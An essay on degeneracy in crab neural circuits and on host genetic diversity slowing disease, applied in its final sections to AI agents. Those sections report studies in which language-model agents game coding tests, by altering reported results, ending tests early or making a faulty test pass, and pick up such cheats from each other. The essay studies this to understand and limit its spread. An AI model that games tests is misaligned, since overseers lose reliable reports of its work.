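Each neuron's behaviour depends on its ion channels, pores that let electric current through its membrane. The conductance of a channel type is how easily current flows through it. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports that when researchers measured the same neuron in different crabs, any given parameter, such as a conductance, varied two- to sixfold. The crabs' rhythms were still nearly the same.

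This is degeneracy, which differs from redundancy because the structures that do the same job are not copies. Two electric pumps that drain a tank are redundant, and a power cut stops both. Replacing one pump with a siphon makes the system degenerate, and the tank keeps draining during a power cut. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) explain in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* that degeneracy is possible in nerve circuits because different types of ion channel have overlapping effects. A neuron with less of one channel can make up for it with more of another.

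### Twenty million model circuits

*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) tested how precisely such a circuit must be tuned by simulating every combination of a limited set of parts. One model neuron represented each of the three groups, with five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which gives 150 combinations. Each of the seven synapses, or connections, had five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to almost fix the receiving neuron's voltage. That made 135,000 combinations of strengths and 20,250,000 circuits in all.

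About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters, which have the same kind of circuit. They measured 15 features, such as the length of each burst, and passed a model circuit only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Of the 20 million circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed. These included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered their full range of strengths. The seventh, from LP to PY, was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits, as it is in real animals.

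Prinz and colleagues picked three successful circuits and looked for others that differed from them by less than 10% on all 15 features. They found between 207 and 633 matches for each, and most synapses still varied over their whole range. The variety among the lobsters therefore doesn't explain why successful circuits differ inside.

A model can show that many solutions are possible, but not that animals use them. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of simulated circuits was adequate evidence for how real circuits are built, and concluded that the question remained open. The measured differences between crabs are more direct evidence, though they don't show that real circuits vary as widely as the simulated ones.

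The parameters of a degenerate circuit still matter. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) studied a version of the model with 31 adjustable parameters. They found two very different settings that gave nearly the same rhythm, and a path between them along which the rhythm persisted. Moving off the path in certain directions quickly destroyed it. When they drew each parameter separately from the values seen in working circuits, the circuits rarely worked, because the parameters can vary widely only if they vary together.

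For the same reason, the average of several working solutions may not work. Marder describes 164 model neurons that each fired one spike per burst, while a neuron built from their average conductances fired three. Model soups, which are made by averaging the weights of several networks, fail in a similar way when the networks had different random starts.

### What heat reveals

Temperature is a demanding test because it affects every part of the circuit at once, and not equally. Biologists describe the effect with a number called Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C:

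rate at temperature T = (rate at T₀) · Q10^((T − T₀)/10)

Suppose two opposing processes balance at 11°C, one with a Q10 of 2 and the other with a Q10 of 3. At 21°C the second is 1.5 times as fast as the first, and at 31°C it is 2.25 times as fast. A circuit that relies on their balance may fail.

In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012), Tang, Taylor and colleagues removed the stomach's nervous system from each of 32 crabs and heated it in steps from 7°C to 31°C. Up to 23°C, the rhythm sped up about fourfold while its phases barely changed, and the circuits behaved much alike. Above 23°C, they began to "crash", or lose their rhythm, at different temperatures and in different ways. In some, the LP neuron fell silent while the others kept bursting. In others, the PY neurons fired continuously while the rest fell silent. In still others, a normal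 rhythm stopped and restarted.

The crashes were reversible, since the rhythm returned when the tissue cooled. Tang and colleagues heated one circuit to 31°C twice, and it failed in much the same way both times. This suggests that how it failed depended on the circuit itself and not on chance events during the test. But the researchers reported only on circuits that recovered a clear rhythm at 11°C, so the results exclude any that heat had permanently damaged.

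Tang and colleagues argue that circuits with similar parameters should crash in similar ways, so differences in how they crash suggest that their parameters differ. The argument is sound, but it gives little indication of how large the parameter differences are. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) found that models with very similar behaviour at 11°C could diverge greatly at high temperatures. They also used a drug to isolate the pacemaker from the rest of the circuit in 14 preparations. As the temperature rose to 31°C, three pacemakers kept speeding up, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven crashed. In some crashes the oscillation shrank gradually to nothing, and in others it stopped abruptly. A simple model reproduced both kinds of crash, and its exact parameters at 11°C determined which occurred.

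Many of the settings that work at one temperature fail at others. According to Marder, random searches rarely find combinations of Q10 values that keep a model working over a wide range. Yet almost all real crabs have circuits that do work over a wide range, and Marder credits evolution with favouring the combinations that make this possible. The sea where these crabs live ranges from about 8°C to 24°C, which is close to the range in which their circuits behave alike, and the circuits diverge in conditions the crabs seldom meet.

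### Cold failures

Cooling also stops the rhythm, but the circuits fail more uniformly than they do when heated. Stein, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, tested two other species of crab. In ten Asian shore crabs kept at 15°C, the circuits crashed at an average of 31.7°C when heated (standard deviation 3.0°C) and 1.6°C when cooled (standard deviation 0.8°C). The LP neuron typically dropped out first in the cold, whereas failures in the heat took many forms.

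Part of this contrast comes from how the experiment was done. Three of the ten circuits never crashed in the cold because the cooling system couldn't make them cold enough. Stein and colleagues left these circuits out of the average, which makes the crash temperatures in the cold look less varied. The contrast was also smaller in the other species, the European shore crab, where the standard deviations were 2.2°C for hot crashes and 1.4°C for cold ones. In Asian shore crabs that had spent two months at 25°C, the contrast almost disappeared, with standard deviations of 1.3°C and 1.1°C.

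### A robust animal or a varied population

A crab population could survive a heatwave because each crab copes well, or because the crabs differ and a few happen to cope. The shore crab data allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. The table shows estimates of how many circuits would still work at two temperatures, assuming that crash temperatures follow a bell curve. The middle row is hypothetical.

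| Crabs | Average hot crash | Standard deviation | Working at 30°C | Working at 35°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept at 15°C | 31.7°C | 3.0°C | 72% | 14% |
| Same average, less variety | 31.7°C | 1.3°C | 91% | under 1% |
| After two months at 25°C | 37.4°C | 1.3°C | nearly 100% | 96% |

Variety among circuits helps when the heat is beyond what the average circuit can stand, because a few exceptional ones keep working. In milder heat it hurts, because the weakest circuits fail when an average one would not. Acclimation, the slow adjustment to a new temperature, protects every individual instead of relying on a few exceptions, and it does much better than variety at both levels of heat. These estimates come from eight to ten animals per group and concern the stomach rhythm rather than survival.

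Acclimation can affect a crab's circuits in ways that don't show at ordinary temperatures. Tang and colleagues had kept their crabs at 7°C, 11°C or 19°C for at least three weeks. Between 11°C and 23°C, circuits from all three groups had practically the same rhythm, but at 31°C those from crabs kept at 7°C were the least regular. Marder reports the same pattern in crabs from the ocean. At 11°C, circuits from crabs caught in 2006, 2012, 2016 and 2021 all looked normal. By 31°C, those from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the water was warmer, still had a strong rhythm.

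Neuromodulators also help individual circuits cope with temperature changes. These chemicals change how a circuit's neurons respond, and many are released by neurons outside the circuit. Haddad and Marder found in *Circuit robustness to temperature perturbation is altered by neuromodulators* that removing the natural supply destabilised the rhythm as the temperature changed. Adding either the neuromodulator proctolin or the drug oxotremorine made the rhythm more robust, but serotonin made it less so.

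A circuit can partly recover from such a loss on its own. In *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness*, More-Potdar and Golowasch (2023) cut off the supply and measured how much three of the rhythm's phases varied between 9°C and 30°C. Within half an hour, all three varied much more than in intact circuits. After 24 hours, with the supply still cut, two were back to normal and the third had improved. The mechanism is unknown, but they think the neurons probably rebalance many conductances at once and settle on another working combination. Degeneracy would then help the individual, because a circuit with many possible solutions has more ways to recover.

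Neuromodulators also make the crabs' rhythms more alike. Schneider, Cronin and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, found that removing neuromodulators roughly doubled the relative spread in rhythm speed among 15 animals. Adding one, two and then three neuromodulators, at the same moderate total dose, steadily reduced the spread. A very low dose had no such effect. Together with the heating experiments, this suggests that the conditions that make each circuit robust also hide the variety among circuits, so the crabs' robustness doesn't come from that variety.

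### Developmental noise

Hiesinger and Hassan argue that developmental noise can produce either reliable or variable brains, depending on what happens after the random step. Suppose a growing nerve fibre sends out thin feelers in random directions, and each has a 10% chance of touching the right target. If the fibre keeps any contact it makes, at least one of 50 feelers will find the target with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, so nearly every animal forms the connection, though by a different path.

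Without such a correcting step, the randomness remains in the finished brain. If each of 800 cells independently has a 70% chance of becoming type A, almost every animal will have between 530 and 590 type A cells. The total varies little, but which cells become type A differs from animal to animal, even between identical twins. This variation matters only if behaviour depends on which cells are type A, rather than on how many there are.

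*Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a computer model to explore a possible benefit of random variation in wiring. In the model, a genome specifies the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a neuron of another, and each individual gets its own random wiring from those probabilities. The population's average fitness was higher than that of a single network built from the average connection probabilities. The benefit was greater in large networks and in changeable environments.

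The comparison with an average network needs care, since the average of several working circuits may not work, as the model neurons showed. The stronger argument for random wiring is that it can help a genome survive in an unpredictable world, which a simpler example than the paper's illustrates. Suppose all the offspring of one genome are suited to heat, so its numbers triple in a hot year and fall to a fifth in a cold year. A second genome produces, by developmental chance, half heat-suited and half cold-suited offspring, so its numbers grow by a factor of (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6 every year. After one hot year and one cold year, the first has 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its original numbers and the second has 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 times. Both have an average yearly growth factor of 1.6, but only the second genome persists.

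Selection can favour random wiring here only if survivors reproduce, so that growth multiplies from year to year, and pass on the genome that generates variety but not their own successful wiring. The weather must also affect the whole population together. Success must be measured for the genome rather than the individual, because individuals with the wrong wiring still die. A developer who trains and releases a single network makes only one random draw, so this argument gives no reason to expect protection unless many networks run and someone can replace those that fail.

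### Recurrent networks trained on the same task

The closest artificial counterparts of the crab circuit are recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back in at every time step and can therefore keep a rhythm or remember an earlier input. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak trained many such networks on tasks borrowed from neuroscience, such as reproducing a time interval. Networks that had learned the same task differed in their internal activity, and these differences grew when the researchers tested the networks beyond the range of their training.

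A network trained on intervals of up to one second might have learned a rule that also works for two seconds, or it might answer every longer interval with one second. Both kinds of network give the same answers within the training range. Turner and colleagues sorted the solutions to each task into a handful of types, and the networks' activity on the ordinary task partly predicted the type. In a tiny network with two neurons, they traced the type of solution back to the starting weights. Language models trained from different seeds can also match on ordinary tests but differ on unfamiliar sentences.

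But ordinary training doesn't find every available solution. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Qian and Pehlevan start from evidence that networks trained on the same task often converge on effectively the same simple solution. They then trained more networks, penalizing them according to how well a linear formula could predict their activity from that of the ordinary networks. The resulting solutions worked differently by several measures and sometimes did better on harder or unfamiliar versions of the task.

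The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because many networks can fall into a handful of types. A new seed may produce only another version of a common solution, so a developer who wants different solutions may have to train models explicitly to differ. Even that doesn't guarantee robustness, because the alternative solutions did better only in some cases.

### Varied neurons within one network

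Neurons within a single brain also differ, for example in their time constants, which determine how quickly an input's effect fades. After 50 milliseconds, a simple neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds retains 0.7% of the effect, while one with a time constant of 100 milliseconds retains 61%. A network with both kinds of neuron can respond to rapid and slow changes.

In *Neural Heterogeneity Promotes Robust Learning* (2021), Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues trained networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. Networks with varied time constants learned more reliably and performed better than networks of identical neurons, mainly on tasks where timing carried much of the information, such as recognising sounds. When training could adjust the time constants, their final distribution resembled the one biologists measure in brains. This variety gives a network a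 wider range of parts to compute with, but it doesn't make separate networks fail on different inputs, because they could all have the same mixture of neurons.

### Self-regulation and inheritance

In both crab circuits and trained networks, many different internal arrangements can perform the same task, and stress can reveal and help identify differences that ordinary tests miss. Onasch and Gjorgjieva built 7,690 model circuits of two neurons that fired alternately, then strengthened or weakened one type of ion channel at a time. Circuits that had behaved alike often responded very differently, and certain combinations of conductances predicted the response even when the other conductances were unknown.

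The comparison doesn't extend to repair. A crab's circuit keeps adjusting itself throughout life, over hours after losing its neuromodulators and over weeks as the sea warms. Prinz and colleagues suggest that an animal may regulate the rhythm itself rather than the value of any one conductance. Gradient descent also adjusts many weights to produce a given output, but it usually stops before the network is used. Most networks then can't move to another of their many solutions when their inputs change.

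Crabs also inherit the genes that build and regulate their circuits, so selection over many generations can favour circuit settings that work in both cold and warm water. Networks trained from new random seeds have no such inheritance. Fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model inherit its weights, but selection favours robust copies only if someone tests them under stress and builds on those that pass.

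## Genetic diversity and the spread of disease

Infection spreads from host to host, whereas heat acts on each crab separately. Diversity may therefore protect even hosts with no resistance, by surrounding them with others that the parasite can't infect. Biologists call the vulnerability of uniform populations the monoculture effect, after epidemics that devastated uniform crops. AI agents that read each other's work might be vulnerable in a similar way.

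### Why a parasite spreads faster among identical hosts

Paplauskas (2025), in *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model*, gives a standard formula for the rate at which a healthy host becomes infected:

λ = c · v · I/N

Here c is the rate of contact between hosts, v is the chance of infection per contact, and I/N is the infected share of the population. The same quantities determine how many new infections one case causes early in an outbreak:

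R = contacts while infectious × chance of infection per contact × share of hosts the parasite can infect

An outbreak grows if R, the average number of hosts each case infects, is above one, and dies out if it is below one. Suppose an infected host has ten contacts and a 30% chance of infecting each one that is susceptible. If every host is susceptible, R is 3, and one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. If three-quarters of the hosts are resistant and the two types are mixed at random, R falls to 10 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and an outbreak that starts with one case averages 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 cases in total, including the first. Susceptible hosts are as easy to infect as before, but they meet fewer infected neighbours.

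Diversity can protect a population even if no host resists every strain. If there are four equally common genotypes and each strain of the parasite can infect only one of them, every strain has an R of 0.75. Biologists call this "matching alleles" infection, because it depends on a precise match between host and parasite. In "gene-for-gene" infection, one strain may be able to infect every genotype. The table also includes a generalist strain of this kind, which has half the specialist's chance of infection per contact.

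| Host population | R for a specialist strain | R for a generalist strain |
|---|---|---|
| One genotype, which the specialist can infect | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two equally common genotypes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Four equally common genotypes | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Mixing host genotypes stops a pathogen that specializes in one genotype but has no effect on a generalist that can infect them all. Mixing also does little if each genotype grows in its own large block, since most contacts are then between identical hosts.

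### The rice trial in Yunnan

In *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, Zhu and colleagues (2000) tested on a large scale whether planting mixtures of rice varieties would control rice blast, a fungal disease. They worked with farmers in Yunnan Province, China, to plant mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, along with control plots of single varieties. The mixtures combined susceptible glutinous rice with resistant hybrid rice, according to Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the study.

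Susceptible varieties yielded 89% more in the mixtures than when grown alone, and blast on them was 94% less severe. By the end of the trial, farmers had stopped using fungicides. The comparison covers only susceptible plants, so it measures the protection they got from their neighbours and not the health of the hybrids.

The yield figure is harder to interpret. ECHOcommunity, a website on agricultural development, notes that the taller glutinous plants may also have received more light in the mixtures, and that some combinations of varieties did not control blast. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests one reason why others did. Blast populations specialise on one or the other of two rice subspecies, and the trial mixed both, so many spores may have landed on plants they infect poorly.

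### Experiments and natural populations

*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 2,004 effect sizes from 102 studies. Each effect size compares levels of parasitism between host populations with more and less genetic diversity.

| Type of study | Number of studies | Parasitism in more diverse populations |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with crops | 55 | about 50% lower |
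| Experiments with other hosts | 25 | about 20% lower |
| Surveys of natural populations | 22 | no consistent difference |

The rice result is therefore well above average, even for crops. Results also varied widely within each group. Gibson and Nguyen cite an analysis of wheat stem rust in which mixtures had 28% less disease on average, but some had more disease than single varieties. Gibson and Nguyen had expected crops to benefit most, because a single gene often determines a crop's resistance and breeders know which varieties resist which diseases, so they can choose mixtures that are likely to work.

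The surveys and experiments are compatible, because in nature parasites can also affect genetic diversity. Parasites that attack the most common genotype give rare ones an advantage, so heavy parasitism can make a population more diverse. A survey that measures diversity and parasitism at a single point in time can't separate this from the protective effect of diversity. Among threatened species, more diverse populations did have fewer parasites (a correlation of −0.54), perhaps because other factors, such as shrinking numbers, determine their diversity. The experiments and surveys also covered mostly different species, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

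### Effects on how much epidemics vary

The average size of epidemics can hide the risk of an unusually large one. Paplauskas (2026) argues in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* that host diversity also affects how much epidemics vary in size, and that whether it increases or decreases this variation depends on the parasite's diversity.

Suppose ten populations each have a single, different genotype, and a strain that can infect only one of those genotypes reaches them all. One population has a severe epidemic and the other nine have none. If every population instead contains all ten genotypes in equal numbers, the strain can infect at most a tenth of each, so the outcomes are similar. Now suppose ten strains are circulating, one for each genotype. The uniform populations all have severe epidemics, so their outcomes are now similar. The mixed populations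 have smaller epidemics, whose size depends more on chance.

Paplauskas tested this with 211 effect sizes from 48 studies of animals and bacteria. Host diversity reduced the parasites' average success but had no overall effect on its variability. For parasites that infect only one host species, the estimates went in the predicted directions, with host diversity lowering relative variability by about 42% when the parasites were uniform and raising it by about 84% when they were diverse. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero, although the difference between them was. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is still weak, partly because the setting of the studies could explain this difference. Almost all the data on uniform parasites came from laboratories, while about three-quarters of the data on diverse ones came from the field.

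### What protection requires

Mixing host genotypes can slow a disease only if hosts infect one another, the parasite infects some genotypes better than others, and the hosts differ specifically in the trait that determines infection. *Mix and manage* reports a wheat trial in which mixing varieties reduced blast but tended to increase another disease.

*Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how breeders turned a popular rice variety into a set of nearly identical lines with different resistance to blast, a fungal disease. Farmers in Niigata, Japan, planted a mixture of these lines on 94,000 hectares in 2005. Researchers monitored which strains of the fungus were spreading, and managers changed the mixture of seeds in response.

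**Contact between AI systems.** Models that work separately can make correlated errors, but they can't pass errors to each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes monoculture, in which agents share a flaw from the start, from conformity, in which they influence each other. Developers may not know which agents are in contact. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined public software for testing agents and found that two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a default network. The researchers did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak.

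**Matching between behaviour and model.** Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied how cheating on programming tasks passes from one model to another. They trained two small models until they cheated, one by changing how test results were reported and the other by ending the tests early. They then gave other models five examples of code from one of the cheaters. The table shows how often some of these models cheated on new tasks.

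| Model | Changing the reports | Ending the tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The models differ greatly in susceptibility, but there is little sign that particular cheats match particular models. The cheat of changing the reports spread better than the other cheat to all five susceptible models, and GPT-5.5 resisted both. This looks more like a generalist parasite than a set of specialists. Against such a cheat, using only the most resistant model would work better than using a mixture, at least until a cheat appeared that this model did copy.

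A cheat can also change as it spreads. When Hu and colleagues passed code along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, comments justifying the early ending became more common and more persuasive. They then showed code from the sixth step to other models, which could revise their work after failing a test. Of the tasks it had first failed, Qwen3-235B cheated on 83% after seeing this code, compared with 16% after seeing the original cheater's code. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 25% and 5%. Gemini's code may have been easier to follow because Gemini is a more capable programmer than the original cheater. For rice, *The variety mixture strategy assessed in a G × G experiment* leaves open whether a blast strain could evolve to overcome the different defences in a mixture.

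**Differences in the trait attacked.** Models from different companies may still share a weakness if their developers trained them on the same larger model's outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models. Fewer attacks were needed after this kind of distillation. The group's robustness fell faster than its average member's, so testing each model separately would miss part of the problem. In a smaller experiment with image classifiers, models that differed only in their starting weights shared more weaknesses than models with different architectures.

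Distillation is more like breeding many crop varieties from one parent than like infection, because the student models don't need to interact. The comparison used the same groups before and after distillation, so it doesn't prove that the students' shared weaknesses came from the teacher. Training them all on the same material may have made them alike in other ways.

### Cheating in networks of agents

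In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that could see each other's work. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

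Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share reached only 12% when the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty.

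A problem that tempts one agent to cheat may also tempt its neighbours, so the gap between 44% and 2% doesn't prove contagion. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Only six of the 191 agents that were free to choose, about 3%, were neighbours of the planted cheater, so most of the 11% that cheated in the first round can't have copied it. Some may have reacted to seeing honest work fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those that saw no earlier work.

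Experiments that changed only what agents saw give stronger evidence. When Vaid added one example of cheating, marked as accepted, to a team's shared record, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% for the model used in the networks and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

Every agent in the networks was a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, so those experiments did not test the central prediction from the crop experiments, that a mixture would slow the spread. Claude Opus 5.5 may be a suitable resistant model, since it saw an accepted cheat 84 times in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test every time. Researchers could replace a random share of the Luna agents with Opus 5.5 and measure cheating among the remaining Luna agents, as the rice trial measured disease on susceptible plants. If they counted all the agents, cheating would decline even if the mixture didn't slow the spread, because the replacements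 don't cheat.

### What mixing models might achieve

Hu and colleagues derive a formula that gives a rough prediction. Suppose each agent sees k programs that passed the tests, and a small share x of passing programs are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one cheat is about k·x. If it then copies the cheat with probability θ, and agents that see no cheats pass the tests at a rate u, the share of cheats among passing programs in the next round is about

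(k · θ / u) · x

Cheating spreads if the factor k·θ/u is above one. With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, it is 1.25. If a quarter of the agents never copy cheats but pass the tests just as often, the average θ falls to 0.075 and the factor to 0.94, so cheating dies out. Better programmers also slow the spread, because they supply more honest programs. The prediction for mixtures is also untested, because each chain in Hu and colleagues' experiments used copies of one model after the original cheater.

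Experiments on other behaviours suggest that mixing models may not be enough to stop spread. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how preferences spread among language models that evaluate each other's work, using a factor that indicates growth when above one. The factor was 1.40 for fully connected copies of one model and 1.30 for different models. Random evaluations alone gave about 1.19, so mixing removed roughly half of the excess over that baseline. Copies connected in a chain showed no growth, so limiting contact reduced spread more than mixing did.

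In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents from different model families decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. A Qwen model that never cooperated in groups of its own kind always cooperated when grouped with four cooperative models and an elected manager. The influence was beneficial here, but it spread easily between model families.

Making every agent resistant may be simpler than mixing models. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread by persuading agents to pass them on. They expected ideas to have more trouble surviving intact in a mixed population, but didn't test this. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune, without changing the model. But in Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning about an unmarked cheat, and 82% did when the record marked the cheat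 as accepted. Someone must also anticipate a threat to write a warning about it. A mixture could help against an unforeseen threat, but only if some of its models happened to resist it.
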